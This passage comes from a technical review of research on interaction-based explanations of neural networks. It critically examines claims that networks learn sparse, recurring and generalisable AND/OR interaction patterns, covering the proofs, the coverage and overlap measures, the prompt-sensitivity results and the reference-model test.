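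In their 2023 study of symbolic concepts, Li and Zhang raised the doubt that an interaction might be "just a mathematical transformation" of the output and represent nothing the network learned. They proposed four requirements for a learned pattern: a few interactions should explain each output, the same ones should recur in other inputs of the category, they should recur in other networks trained on the task, and each should push consistently towards or away from a category. They support these requirements with experiments but acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof. The first requirement, sparsity, is the easiest to test because the test needs only one network and one input at a time.

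Sparsity is worth testing because some functions need many AND interactions to explain them. If the 1,024 scores for ten variables were independent random numbers, well over half of the AND interactions would exceed 5 per cent of the strongest one. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives other examples, such as a sine of the sum of the inputs, or a rule that recognises sky when any one of many blue patches is visible.

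Sparsity also depends on the type of interaction. One of their examples is a function that scores +1 when an odd number of variables is visible and −1 when the number is even. All of its AND interactions are nonzero, and their size doubles with each variable added to the group, reaching 1,024 for a group of ten. The parity description that SPEX uses needs only one coefficient for the same function. A long list of AND interactions can therefore mean that the network computes a simple function that ANDs describe badly.

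### Counting salient interactions

Zhang and colleagues (August 2026) made the broadest count. They tested four image classifiers, language models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, and PointNet, which classifies 3D shapes from points on their surface. The inputs were 1,000 photographs, 100 sentences on subjects such as trade and public health, and 100 motorbikes. Ten variables give 1,024 possible AND interactions and 1,024 possible OR interactions, for a total of 2,048 candidates. PointNet had nine variables and therefore 1,024 candidates. They called an interaction salient if its absolute effect exceeded 2 per cent of the average difference between the scores of the complete and the fully masked input.

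The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, depending on the network. Zhang and colleagues kept only the 100 strongest interactions for each input, added a constant to make up for the dropped ones, and predicted the scores of all its masked versions. The predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.997, with little variation between networks.

Earlier studies by the same research group found similar numbers with different thresholds:

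| Study | Networks | Threshold for a salient interaction | Average number per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhang | Tabular, image and 3D-shape networks | 5% of the strongest effect | About 20–80 |
| Ren, Gao and colleagues | Three language models | 5% of the strongest effect | 29–51 |
| Ren, Gao and colleagues | Small network for tabular data | 10% of the strongest effect | 54 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Image, language and 3D-shape networks | 2% of the average score difference | 10–79 |

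If the threshold is tied to the strongest effect, one very large interaction raises it and can make all the others look negligible. Whether a set of salient interactions counts as small also depends on the number of candidates. One of Li and Zhang's datasets records the strength of seven wifi signals, which gives only 128 groups of variables, so even 20 salient interactions would be about a sixth of the total.

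Averages can also hide inputs with many salient interactions. For the language model OPT-1.3B, Ren, Gao and colleagues report an average of 29 per sentence, with a standard deviation of 52. Since no sentence can have fewer than zero, these figures imply that at least one had more than 120.

An $R^2$ of 0.997 from 100 terms is much better than chance, since the best 100 parities would explain only about 43 per cent of the variation in 1,024 independent random scores. A model with no joint effects is a harder comparison. The counts include interactions of order one, which are the separate effects of single variables, and these could make up most of the salient interactions in a network that has 10.2 on average. Kang and colleagues found that LIME, which ignores joint effects, reached 0.83 on short film reviews. To show that groups matter, an investigator should report the $R^2$ of the ten single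 variables alone beside that of the full list.

The error on the complete input is also worth reporting separately. Every AND and OR interaction is active there, so the error includes all the small effects that the investigator dropped, but one input among 1,024 has almost no influence on $R^2$.

### The 2023 proof

Ren, Gao and colleagues also tried to prove that sparsity is to be expected. Their proof covers AND interactions and relies on averages. Let $\bar u(k)$ be the average gain in score over the fully masked input when exactly $k$ variables are visible, taken over every choice of $k$ variables. In the invented face detector, $\bar u(1) = 0.67$, $\bar u(2) = 1.67$ and $\bar u(3) = 8$. The proof has three conditions:

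1. Interactions above some order $M$ have no effect.
2. The average gain $\bar u(k)$ never falls as $k$ increases.
3. The average gain does not collapse under masking. For some positive constant $p$ and any $m' \le m$, $\bar u(m') \ge (m'/m)^p\, \bar u(m)$. With $p = 1$, for example, showing half of the variables must preserve at least half of the gain.

The averages matter because they determine the total effect of each order. Let $A(k)$ be the sum of all interactions of order $k$. A particular group of $k$ variables is fully visible in a fixed share of the ways to show $m$ variables, so

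$$\bar u(m) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\binom{m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, A(k).$$

For the face detector, $A(1) = 2$, $A(2) = 1$ and $A(3) = 5$, and the formula gives the correct value, $\bar u(2) = \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 = 1.67$. Ren, Gao and colleagues prove that under the three conditions the size of each $A(k)$ grows with the number of variables $n$ roughly as $n^{p+\delta}$, where $\delta$ is a correction term. The number of possible groups grows much faster. Ten variables have 252 possible groups of five, and twenty have 15,504.

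The last step turns a limit on the total into a limit on the count. Let $\tau$ be the threshold for a salient interaction, and let $\eta(k)$ be the share of the total strength at order $k$ that survives when positive and negative effects cancel:

$$\eta(k) = \frac{A(k)}{\sum_{|S|=k} |I(S)|}.$$

Each salient interaction contributes at least $\tau$ to the denominator of $\eta(k)$, so there can be at most $|A(k)| / (\tau\,|\eta(k)|)$ of them. For example, suppose the interactions of order two add up to 4, and this is a quarter of their total strength because positive and negative interactions partly cancel. Their total strength is then 16, so at most 32 of them can exceed a threshold of 0.5.

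The limit becomes useless when the interactions almost cancel out. In the detector with interchangeable eyes, the interaction between the eyes is −2 and the interaction between the nose and mouth is +2. $A(2)$ and $\eta(2)$ are both zero, so the formula gives no limit, even though there are only two interactions.

### Do real networks meet the conditions?

Ren, Gao and colleagues checked the conditions on 1,000 sentences from a question-answering dataset, with ten words of each sentence as variables.

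| Language model | Sentences with a rising average | Salient interactions in these | Salient interactions in the rest | Upper limit from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29 | 43 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 51 | 80 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30 | 66 | 184 |

The limits are about six times the real counts, but well below the 1,024 possible groups. The proof does not apply to the 10 to 15 per cent of sentences whose average falls at some point, yet their lists are also fairly short. The proof's conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for sparsity, and something else must explain it in these sentences.

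The first condition hardly restricts these experiments, because Ren, Gao and colleagues set $M$ to 9 for ten variables, which excludes only the group containing all ten. It is more questionable as a general principle. They defend it by arguing that an interaction among 100 variables would disappear as soon as any one was masked, and that networks rarely learn such over-fitted patterns. But an investigator wants to find out, among other things, whether a network has learned them.

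The third condition held with values of $p$ between about 0.9 and 1.5. The face detector needs $p$ to be at least 3.9, because its score jumps from an average of 1.67 to 8 when the last part appears. A network that responded only to three particular variables out of ten would fail the condition for every value of $p$, since showing one or two variables would gain nothing, even though the network would have exactly one interaction. The third condition describes networks that gather evidence gradually, and the measured values of $p$ suggest that these language models mostly do. This result gives little support for features that work only as a whole.

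### The 2026 proof

Zhang and colleagues replaced these with two conditions and included OR interactions. They scale the scores so that the fully masked input scores 0 and the complete input less than 1. The average score $\bar v(k)$ with $k$ variables visible must rise as $k$ increases, and it must do so smoothly, without sharp bends:

$$|\bar v(k+2) - 2\bar v(k+1) + \bar v(k)| \le \frac{C}{n}.$$

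The constant $C$ sets how much bending is allowed. A network that responds to only three of ten variables meets this condition more easily. Its largest bend is 0.067 of the full score, which is allowed for any $C$ of at least 0.67.

The limit on the number of salient interactions is

$$U = \frac{M}{\eta\,\epsilon}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is both the threshold for a salient interaction and the largest error allowed in reproducing any score. $M$, which stood for an order earlier, is now the smallest total strength that can reproduce the average curve to within $\epsilon$ when the AND interactions of each order are added into one sum and the OR interactions of each order into another. The factor $\eta$ again measures how much strength remains after cancellation.

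If the average rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, as it does when each variable contributes independently, $M$ is about 1. With $\epsilon$ at 0.02, the limit is then about 133 interactions at the average $\eta$ for language models (0.376) and about 202 at the average for image networks (0.247). In about 3 per cent of the language inputs and 13 per cent of the images, $\eta$ was 0.1 or less, so the limit is at least 500.

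Zhang and colleagues did not derive $\eta$ from theory, so they had to measure it. This requires knowing the strength of every interaction, at which point one could simply count the salient ones. The limit therefore helps to explain why a list is short but cannot replace measuring the interactions. Zhang and colleagues also estimated typical values of $M$ by simulation. For each setting, they drew 10,000 random curves that meet the conditions and reported the 95th percentile, so one curve in twenty needs a larger $M$.

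The argument for sparsity mixes proof and measurement as follows:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The full set of interactions reproduces every masked score | Proved for any function |
| The average score rises as the investigator reveals more variables | Measured; true for most inputs |
| The average score does not collapse (2023) or bend sharply (2026) | Measured; true for most inputs |
| The total effect of each order is limited (2023) | Proved from the conditions |
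| Positive and negative effects do not cancel almost completely | Measured |
| The number of salient interactions is limited | Proved, given the measured cancellation |

### What the conditions leave out

Both proofs depend only on average scores, so they cannot show whether a feature is sensible or accidental. The average curve is the same whether the three variables that a network responds to are eyes, nose and mouth or a sleeve, a car door and a patch of sky. It also stays the same if an interaction moves from one pair of variables to another.

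Ren, Gao and colleagues see the use of averages as a strength. Revealing one variable may lower the score, because it may be irrelevant or count against the class, but such cases mostly even out over all the ways of choosing variables. This is a good reason to expect the conditions to hold widely. They attribute sparsity to the task rather than the network's design, because a network that has to cope with partly hidden objects will respond smoothly to masking. The proof supports this only for sparsity and doesn't establish what the interactions mean.

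The researchers are cautious about this. Zhang and colleagues describe their method as projecting the network's patterns onto AND and OR interactions, and accept that the result is "not fully equivalent" to the function the network computes. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) were more cautious in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*. Despite the theorems, they did "not yet deem" interactions to be faithful primitives, and looked for interactions that two networks share.

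### How much of the sparsity comes from the method?

The AND-OR description has about twice as many adjustable effects as scores to reproduce, and the optimisation picks the version with the smallest total strength. This favours short lists for any function. Even for random scores, an exact solution with the smallest total strength never needs more non-zero effects than there are scores, so about half of the 2,048 candidates can be zero even if the network has learned no structure. Allowing a small error in each score removes more effects.

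Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisation encourages sparsity, but reply that whether the results are sparse is still an empirical question. This is fair, because the guarantee covers only half of the candidates, while they found that fewer than one in twelve were salient even in the least sparse network. The optimisation alone cannot account for a difference that large.

They also argue that sparsity is not a side effect of network size, because the counts stayed fairly stable from small to large models. This is weaker evidence. All the models had the same number of variables and went through the same optimisation, so the counts would also be stable if the method produced most of the sparsity.

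Ren, Li and colleagues have better evidence that the number of interactions needed depends on the network. Using the same method on tabular data, they needed fewer interactions to explain the same share of the output after adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it. But they also tuned the baseline values, which made their counts lower than they would be with fixed baselines.

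Preselecting the variables may also shorten the lists of interactions. Because the rest of the input stays visible, opposite effects can cancel and leave a measured interaction near zero. A low count for ten variables therefore does not show that the whole input has few interactions, which only a method that masks the whole input can test.

### Evidence from sparse Fourier methods

SPEX and ProxySPEX, developed at other universities, can mask any word of a long input and use parities in place of AND and OR interactions. Kang and colleagues report that only about $10^{-100}$ per cent of the possible coefficients in their descriptions were non-zero. That share would be tiny whatever the network did, because an input of 1,000 words has about $10^{301}$ coefficients and SPEX can identify only as many as its tens of thousands of network runs allow.

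The better evidence is how well the short lists predict scores for masks not used to build the lists. The predictions were nearly perfect for the shortest reviews and much less accurate for long reviews and questions. The remaining error could come from many small effects or from a few large ones that SPEX missed. Kang and colleagues say that their method can fail when the interactions are not sparse. The results therefore support sparsity strongly for short inputs and only partly for long ones.

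Interactions can be tested by changing the input or the network, as well as by predicting scores. When Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to choose which words to remove, the output changed over 20 per cent more than when they used methods that ignore interactions. They also treated a language model's attention heads (the components that move information between words) as the variables, and could remove more heads when they took interactions into account.

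Sparsity in AND interactions is evidence of sparsity in parity coefficients, and vice versa, only when the groups are small. A single AND interaction in a large group expands into very many parity coefficients, and a single parity over a large group expands into very many AND interactions. A short list of parities for a long review is therefore good evidence that few pairs and triples matter, but weak evidence about larger groups.

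### Comparison with untrained networks

These results don't show that the sparsity comes from learning. Zhang and colleagues counted interactions in trained networks, and a short list of interactions would be less remarkable if a network with random weights also produced one.

In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues sampled small networks with random weights and found that simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. Kang and colleagues cite this as a reason to expect sparse interactions. But a function that is simple by another measure can still have many AND and OR interactions.

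A result from Zhang and colleagues' own study suggests the opposite. They trained an image network, VGG-16, for 256 rounds from random weights. In the early rounds, interactions among many variables weakened relative to interactions among few. The untrained network therefore had relatively more strength in large groups, and because there are many more large groups than pairs, it probably had more salient interactions. They measured the relative strength of interactions at each order, not the number of salient ones, so this evidence is only indirect.

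To test whether the short list of salient interactions depends on training, an investigator can replace the trained weights with random ones, keep the images, masks and baseline the same, and compare the number of salient interactions and the $R^2$ of the strongest 10, 25, 50 and 100. The threshold for salience has to scale with each network's range of scores, because an untrained network's output may hardly change when its input does. A comparison with a network trained on random labels would show whether the short list depends on learning anything that generalises.

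A network that memorised its training examples could pass the sparsity test. It could recognise one photograph by a sleeve and a car door, the next by a lamp and a window, and so on, so that each photograph had a short list of interactions and no two lists overlapped. Ren, Gao and colleagues argue that sparse interactions must also recur across inputs, because otherwise the total number of patterns in the network would be "explosively large". But networks that fit random labels already store something specific to each example, so a large total is no reason to rule out this kind of memorisation.

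## Checking that the same interactions recur across images and networks

A short list of interactions for each photograph is weak evidence of a learned pattern if the lists have nothing in common. Li and Zhang therefore devised a measure for each of their other three requirements: that an interaction recurs in other inputs of the same category, that it recurs in other networks, and that it consistently counts for or against the category.

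All three measurements treat two interactions as the same if they involve the same variables, whatever the variables contain. They therefore work with named parts or the columns of a table, but usually not with grid squares, since the square that holds a nose in one photograph may hold a hat in the next.

### Coverage by a dictionary

To test recurrence across inputs, Li and Zhang built a "dictionary" of the most common interactions in a category:

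1. Compute the interactions of each input and keep the salient ones. In the main experiment, these were the interactions with at least 10 per cent of the strength of the strongest one.
2. Count the inputs in which each interaction is salient.
3. Put the $k$ most frequent interactions into a dictionary $D_k$.
4. For each input $x$, find the share of its salient interactions, $\Omega_x$, that the dictionary contains, and average this share over the inputs:

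$$\rho(k) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{|D_k \cap \Omega_x|}{|\Omega_x|}\right].$$

Suppose one photograph has salient interactions for the eyes alone, for the eyes and mouth, and for a three-part group of eyes, nose and mouth. A second has the mouth alone, the eyes and mouth, and the three-part group. A third has only the three-part group and the hair. A two-entry dictionary containing the three-part group and the eyes and mouth covers two thirds of the salient interactions in each of the first two photographs and half of those in the third, so the average, $\rho(2)$, is about 0.61.

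Li and Zhang found that a dictionary of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60 to 80 per cent of the salient ones across their tabular, image and 3D-shape datasets. When they lowered the salience threshold to 5 per cent, which included weaker interactions, they needed 40 to 150 entries for the same coverage.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how many groups are possible. The wifi data allow only 128 groups, so 100 chosen at random would cover about 78 per cent of any list. With nine or ten variables, the same overlap is much less likely to occur by chance.

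Coverage also depends on how narrowly researchers define the category. X can win at tic-tac-toe in eight ways, and Li and Zhang used only boards on which X held the middle row. This is sensible because each winning line is a different pattern, but the category "person" is far broader. It includes people in profile and people seen from behind, and a photograph taken from behind shows no eyes, nose or mouth that could interact.

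### Faces and motorbikes

Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurement in August 2026 on two datasets with nine annotated parts each. One contained 50 photographs of people wearing eyeglasses from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and was tested with a ResNet-50. The face parts were the forehead, the two eyes, the nose, the two cheeks, the mouth, the chin and the hair. The other dataset contained 100 motorbike shapes, classified by PointNet. A dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0 per cent of the salient interactions in the faces and 68.7 per cent of those in the motorbikes.

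This is the closest the group has come to testing the 2021 face example, but it is not a direct test because the ResNet-50 had learned to detect eyeglasses. The eyes and nose matter for that task because glasses sit there, while the mouth may hardly matter. A direct test would use a network that detects people or faces, and its comparison images would include some photographs without people or faces.

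A dictionary of 100 interactions chosen at random from the 1,024 candidates would cover about 10 per cent of the salient interactions. The real dictionary has an advantage because the researchers chose its entries from the same inputs on which they measured coverage. If each of 50 photographs had 50 salient interactions picked at random, the 100 most frequent would cover about 22 per cent of them, and with 20 per photograph they would cover nearly 30 per cent. The observed coverage of 83.0 per cent is far higher than either figure. Building the dictionary from half of the photographs and measuring coverage on the other half would remove the advantage.

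A more serious limitation is that the coverage figure pools interactions of every order. Nine parts form only 36 pairs, so a dictionary of 100 interactions could hold each individual part and each pair, in both AND and OR versions, with ten places left. The 83.0 per cent coverage could therefore come mostly from individual parts and pairs. To support the face example, an investigator would have to report coverage for groups of three or more parts, and whether the dictionary includes the eyes, nose and mouth as one group.

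Zhang and colleagues do not explain why motorbikes scored lower. Motorbikes may vary more in shape than faces do. PointNet may also have had more salient interactions per input, in which case a dictionary of fixed size would cover a smaller share of them.

### Aligned pictures and shared labels

The choice of data probably raised the coverage as well. Li and Zhang annotated the parts by hand so that they were "aligned over different samples", which makes the count possible. But some of what the researchers credit to the network then comes from the labels. A person has already matched the noses across images, whatever their size, angle and lighting, and the network only has to respond to them similarly.

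Researchers usually use a version of the CelebA portrait dataset that puts the eyes at nearly the same place in every picture. If the ResNet-50 received that version, hiding the left eye replaced almost the same pixels with the same filler each time. A network that reacts to a patch of filler at that spot would then produce the same interaction in all 50 photographs, even if the reaction had nothing to do with eyes.

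Li and Zhang faded the background in steps from the baseline value to the original picture and averaged the interactions over all the steps, instead of treating the background as a variable. This keeps the calculation small, but it dilutes any interaction that depends on a particular background. Those interactions are the least likely to recur, so the averaging also favours finding recurrence.

Li and Zhang also tested faces without hand-drawn parts. They used a program to divide each photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The interactions were still sparse, and some of the strong ones covered recognisable groups such as "two eyes" or "half face". Li and Zhang describe these groups as transferable but give no coverage figure. Such a figure would be hard to produce because superpixels have no shared labels across photographs, so someone would have to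 match them.

Two controls would show how much the set-up contributes. The first, which sparsity also needs, is to measure coverage in a network with random weights. Similar pictures can give similar interactions in any network, so 60 per cent coverage in an untrained ResNet-50 would make 83.0 per cent much less impressive. The second is to shift and rescale the portraits at random before computing the interactions, as long as the network still recognises the glasses.

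### Whether the effect has the same sign

An interaction that raises the score for a class in one picture and lowers it in the next is not evidence for the class. For each group $S$, Li and Zhang counted the inputs in which its effect was salient and positive, $m^+$, and those in which it was salient and negative, $m^-$, and computed

$$\beta(S) = \frac{\max(m^+, m^-)}{m^+ + m^-}.$$

A group that is salient in 20 photographs and raises the score in 17 of them has a $\beta$ of 0.85. The average $\beta$ over all groups, with more weight given to groups that were salient more often, was usually above 0.8.

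The lowest possible score is 0.5, because the more common sign always accounts for at least half of the cases. Groups that are salient in few inputs tend to score higher by chance. A group salient in only one input always scores 1, and if signs were random, groups salient in two or three inputs would average 0.75 and groups salient in ten would average 0.62. The weighting reduces this problem because rare groups count for less. A value of 0.8 is therefore well above chance for frequent groups, but about one appearance in five still has the opposite sign.

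A group of inputs can interact consistently across examples and still be hard to interpret. In PointNet, the light, front wheel and middle frame together raised the motorbike score on all five shapes that Li and Zhang show. The handle, front wheel and front frame together usually lowered it, although all three belong to a motorbike. This may be because the parts are redundant. If any two of them already have the full effect, the interaction of all three is negative. Such an interaction can recur in every motorbike without being a pattern anyone would call a feature.

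### Overlap between networks

If the task determines which patterns are useful, networks that learn it separately should arrive at similar ones. Li and Zhang gave the same input to two networks, $A$ and $B$, and calculated the share of $A$'s salient interactions that were also salient in $B$:

$$\gamma = \frac{|\Omega_A \cap \Omega_B|}{|\Omega_A|}.$$

Some pairs of networks had the same design but different random starting weights, and others had different designs. The overlap ranged from about 0.5 to 0.95, while for random sets of the same size it was usually below 0.05. The results for networks that recognise a handwritten 3 show how much the overlap depends on the threshold for $A$. The threshold for $B$ was always 5 per cent of its strongest effect.

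| Threshold for $A$, as a share of its strongest effect | Two VGG-13 networks | Two VGG-16 networks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Li and Zhang reasonably conclude that networks are more likely to share their strongest interactions, but the high figures come from a lenient test. At a threshold of 30 per cent, only a few of $A$'s interactions remain, and each counts as shared if it appears anywhere in $B$'s much longer list, even with a weak effect or the opposite sign.

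The random comparison is also too easy to beat. About four in five of the 512 possible groups that nine variables can form contain three to six variables, so random lists consist mainly of such groups. If the real salient interactions are mostly single variables and pairs, their lists will overlap more than random ones for that reason alone. Two random lists of 20 share about 4 per cent of their entries when drawn from all 512 groups, but about 44 per cent when drawn from the 45 single variables and pairs. A fair baseline would draw random groups of the same sizes as the salient interactions, and an overlap of 0.56 might be only slightly better than that.

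Shared training data also limit what we can conclude when two networks have the same interactions. Both networks can learn the same accidental pattern from a dataset, and networks that have memorised random labels agree almost perfectly on their training images. The comparison is more informative on unseen images, and even more so when the networks were trained on different data.

### Different lists from the same network

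Chen, Lou and colleagues found that the extracted interactions depend on the random starting values of the optimisation that divides the score between AND and OR, a problem that affects all these comparisons. In *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, they extracted interactions twice from the same BERT network for the same sentences, changing only these starting values, and compared the 100 strongest interactions of each type. The two runs shared 10.9 per cent of the AND interactions and 16.2 per cent of the OR interactions for the smaller BERT, and 17.8 and 20.9 per cent for the larger one.

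With ten variables, two random sets of 100 interactions would share about 10 per cent of their members, so the repeatability of the AND interactions in the smaller network was close to chance. The strongest few are probably more stable, because the hundredth interaction in a ranking may be very weak. Even so, when two networks have different lists, the investigator cannot tell whether the networks differ or the optimisation stopped in different places. The AND formula without any OR part avoids this problem because it gives one answer for a given set of scores.

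The researchers' solution is to extract the interactions of several networks together. Instead of the total strength for each network separately, they minimise

$$\sum_S \max_i |I^{(i)}(S)| \;+\; \alpha \sum_i \sum_S |I^{(i)}(S)|,$$

summed over AND and OR interactions, where $I^{(i)}(S)$ is the effect of group $S$ in network $i$ and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If one network has an effect of 3 for a pair and another has none, the first term adds 3. If both have an effect of 3, it still adds 3. An interaction that one network already has is therefore cheap for the others to have as well. The second term stops the optimisation from filling the lists with redundant small effects. The networks also start from a common division between AND and OR, from which each can depart only by a limited amount.

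In one example, with this method, the two BERT networks shared 25 of their 50 strongest interactions, compared with 16 under separate extraction. Agreement also rose for a pair of language models and for two image networks that recognise digits. Low-order interactions were again the most likely to be shared. The lists of interactions became slightly longer.

The method produces a more stable list of interactions, but it cannot show that networks agree, because it searches for the description in which they agree most. Chen and colleagues found that agreement fell as they raised $\alpha$, which reduces the relative reward for sharing. Applying the method to a trained network and an untrained one would show how much agreement it can produce between networks that have nothing in common.

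### Agreement between language models

Lou and colleagues compared language models from several developers, including Qwen, LLaMA, Gemma and GLM, on 20 financial prompts and 20 from Wikipedia. They chose ten meaningful words from each prompt as the variables and explained the score of a next token that both models in a pair ranked highly. An interaction counted as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign.

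Among the newer models, shared interactions accounted for 61.0 to 77.5 per cent of the score. Interactions overlapped less in older models such as BERT and Falcon-7B. Lou and colleagues suggest that stronger models converge on common patterns of inference.

However, most interactions were not shared. Each model had between 2 and 22 shared interactions per prompt and between 58 and 78 of its own. The two results are compatible because the percentages compare net effects. Suppose the shared interactions add 6 to the score, and the unshared ones add 10 and subtract 8. The net effects are 6 and 2, so the shared interactions account for 75 per cent of the score but only a quarter of the total strength. Lou and colleagues regard the cancelling interactions as noise. They may be right, but the optimisation can return different lists for the same model, so some of the noise may come from the method.

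The choice of token also favours agreement, because the comparison covered only predictions that both models rated highly. Some of the models are related, and the DeepSeek model, for example, is a LLaMA model that DeepSeek trained further. Agreement between unrelated families was also in the upper range, which is better evidence, though all these models learned from large and probably overlapping collections of web text. Zhang and colleagues compared two further pairs and found that the interactions the models shared were mostly of order one and two.

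They also argue that interactions may be more fundamental than individual neurons, which they say do not transfer between models in the same way. They give no measurement for neurons, and there is evidence that some neurons also recur across networks. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) compared four image networks in all twelve ordered pairs and found each time that the more selectively a neuron responded, the more likely it was to have a counterpart in the other network. A weaker version of the pattern held for three small language models.

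### Small changes to a prompt

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a much less favourable result in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They used the Shanghai group's measure, and their corresponding author, Wen Shen, co-wrote the 2023 proof of sparsity. They gave 50 open language models multiple-choice questions in five layouts that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. The variables were the words of the question and its options, which were the same in every layout.

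When a change of layout changed the model's answer, about half of the salient interactions reversed their sign. Between 43 and 47 per cent kept their sign but more than doubled or halved in size, and only 3 to 7 per cent stayed similar. Even when the answer did not change, most interactions were unstable. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, while the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06.

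As that example shows, a reversed sign often need not mean that a pattern now works in the opposite direction. When an interaction disappears, it leaves a small remainder that is as likely to be negative as positive. But a reversal rate of one half is what we would expect if the sign under one layout did not help predict the sign under the other, so it is hard to describe such interactions as stable knowledge about animals and eggs.

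Some of the instability may again come from the optimisation, since Qin and colleagues used the AND-OR division and did not separate its effect from that of the layout. The optimisation cannot explain all of it, because models with more stable interactions also gave more consistent answers. Groups of few words were the most stable, and became more stable with instruction training, larger models and worked examples in the prompt. Groups of many words remained unstable whatever the researchers changed.

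### When the patterns do not recur

These tests are informative only if some networks fail them, and Li and Zhang produced networks that did. They mixed random noise into the wifi data, trained a network on each version and repeated the measurements. As the noise grew stronger, the dictionary covered fewer of the salient interactions and their signs became less consistent. Wrong labels had a similar effect. Both results show that the measurements depend on what a network has learned, at least in a small network with seven inputs.

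They also tested networks on images that contained real patterns the networks did not need for the task. The original task was to tell photographs of birds from patches of background. In the altered version, they coloured every bird blue and every background red. The networks then reached 100 per cent accuracy, compared with about 96 per cent on the original photographs, and a much smaller share of their interaction strength came from groups of several parts. They could classify each picture from the colour of its separate patches, without needing to combine a head with a wing.

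Li and Zhang present this as a failure to learn concepts, which is accurate for multi-part features, but the altered networks would probably still pass the recurrence tests. A blue patch favours "bird" in every photograph, so the single-part effects should recur across pictures with the same sign, and any other network trained on the same pictures would have them too. Networks can therefore have high coverage, overlap and sign consistency while relying on a shortcut that fails on birds that aren't blue.

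## Telling memorised patterns from patterns that generalise

An interaction can be an accident of the training collection even if it recurs in many photographs, as with the blue birds, and a rare but valid pattern may appear in only one. To tell memorised patterns from patterns that generalise, an investigator has to compare the network with others trained on different data.

### The reference-model test

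An interaction generalises if it appears often in both the training data and unseen data and pushes the score in the same direction each time. Checking this directly takes a long search, because a particular group of words may occur in only a handful of test sentences. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, replaced the search with a second network, the reference model, which learns from the unseen data. (They call it a baseline network, but it has nothing to do with the baseline values used in masking.)

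In August 2026 Zhang and colleagues applied the test to VGG-16 and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories. The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the training images into two equal halves with no images in common.
2. Train the target network on one half and the reference model, which has the same design, on the other.
3. Give both networks the same picture, with the same input variables and baseline value, and compute the AND and OR interactions of each.
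4. Keep the salient interactions, using the usual threshold of 2 per cent of the average score difference.
5. Count an interaction as generalising if it is salient in both networks and has the same sign.
6. For each order $k$, divide the total effect of the generalising interactions by the total effect of all the target network's salient interactions. Do this separately for positive and negative effects. For positive effects the ratio is

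$$r^{(k),+} = \frac{S^{(k),+}_{\text{shared}}}{S^{(k),+}}.$$

After 256 rounds of training, the results were:

| Interactions in the target network | Share of effect that generalised |
|---|---|
| Order one | Over 70% |
| Order six | 32.75% |
| All positive interactions | 42.7% |
| All negative interactions | 31.6% |

More than half of the network's interaction strength therefore had no counterpart in the reference model.

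The test works because two networks with no training images in common are unlikely to memorise the same accidental pattern. Suppose the target network recognises the photograph of a person beside a red car from a patch of sleeve and a patch of car door. The reference model never trained on that photograph and is unlikely to combine the same two patches, so the pair should fail the test. To test for memorisation, the picture has to come from the target network's half of the data, because the target network cannot have memorised a picture it never trained on. Zhang and colleagues justify the test differently, reasoning that everything in the reference model generalises to the held-out data because the model trained on that data. This is not quite right, since the reference model can memorise its own training images too.

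Each percentage should be compared with the share expected by chance, which differs by order. If all ten single blocks of a picture had salient effects in both networks, about half of the signs would match even if they were random, so a share of 70 per cent is less impressive than it looks. There are 420 possible interactions of order six. If 20 of them were salient in the reference model, a randomly chosen one would match in both salience and sign only about 2 per cent of the time, far below the 32.75 per cent share. Part of the fall from order one to order six therefore comes from simple interactions being easier to match by chance.

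The extraction method may also have raised the percentages. Zhang and colleagues define a shared interaction as they do in their comparison of language models, where they extracted both models' interactions jointly. Joint extraction looks for the description in which two networks agree most, so if they also used it here, extracting each network's interactions separately would give lower percentages.

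A coincidental pattern that runs through the whole dataset passes the test, because a network trained on half of the blue birds would use the same colour as one trained on the other half. Valid patterns can also fail it. Two networks may rely on different evidence when a picture contains plenty of it, and the optimisation that separates AND from OR patterns can return different lists even for the same network. He and colleagues state that the test assumes the reference model captures the patterns in the held-out data.

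Training a third network on the same half as the target network, but from different starting weights, would help to separate these causes. Suppose the target network shares 43 per cent of its positive effect with the reference model and 45 per cent with the third network. Almost all of the effect it does not share with the reference model would then come from differences between training runs, not from memorised images. If it shared 80 per cent with the third network, most of that unshared effect would depend on the particular images.

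An older measure from the same research group needs no second network. It averages the effect of each interaction over the training inputs and over the test inputs, then divides the overlap of the two sets of averages by their union. An interaction that averages 2 in training and 1.5 in testing scores 0.75. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, computed the score for three image networks and a small BERT, and it fell as the order of the interactions rose. This is weaker evidence than the reference-model test because a low score could come from noise. An interaction with no consistent sign might average +0.1 in training and −0.1 in testing, which counts as no overlap, but its averages over two random halves of the test data could differ just as much. A low score can count as a failure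 to generalise only if it is lower than the score between two such halves.

### Complex interactions disappear and then return

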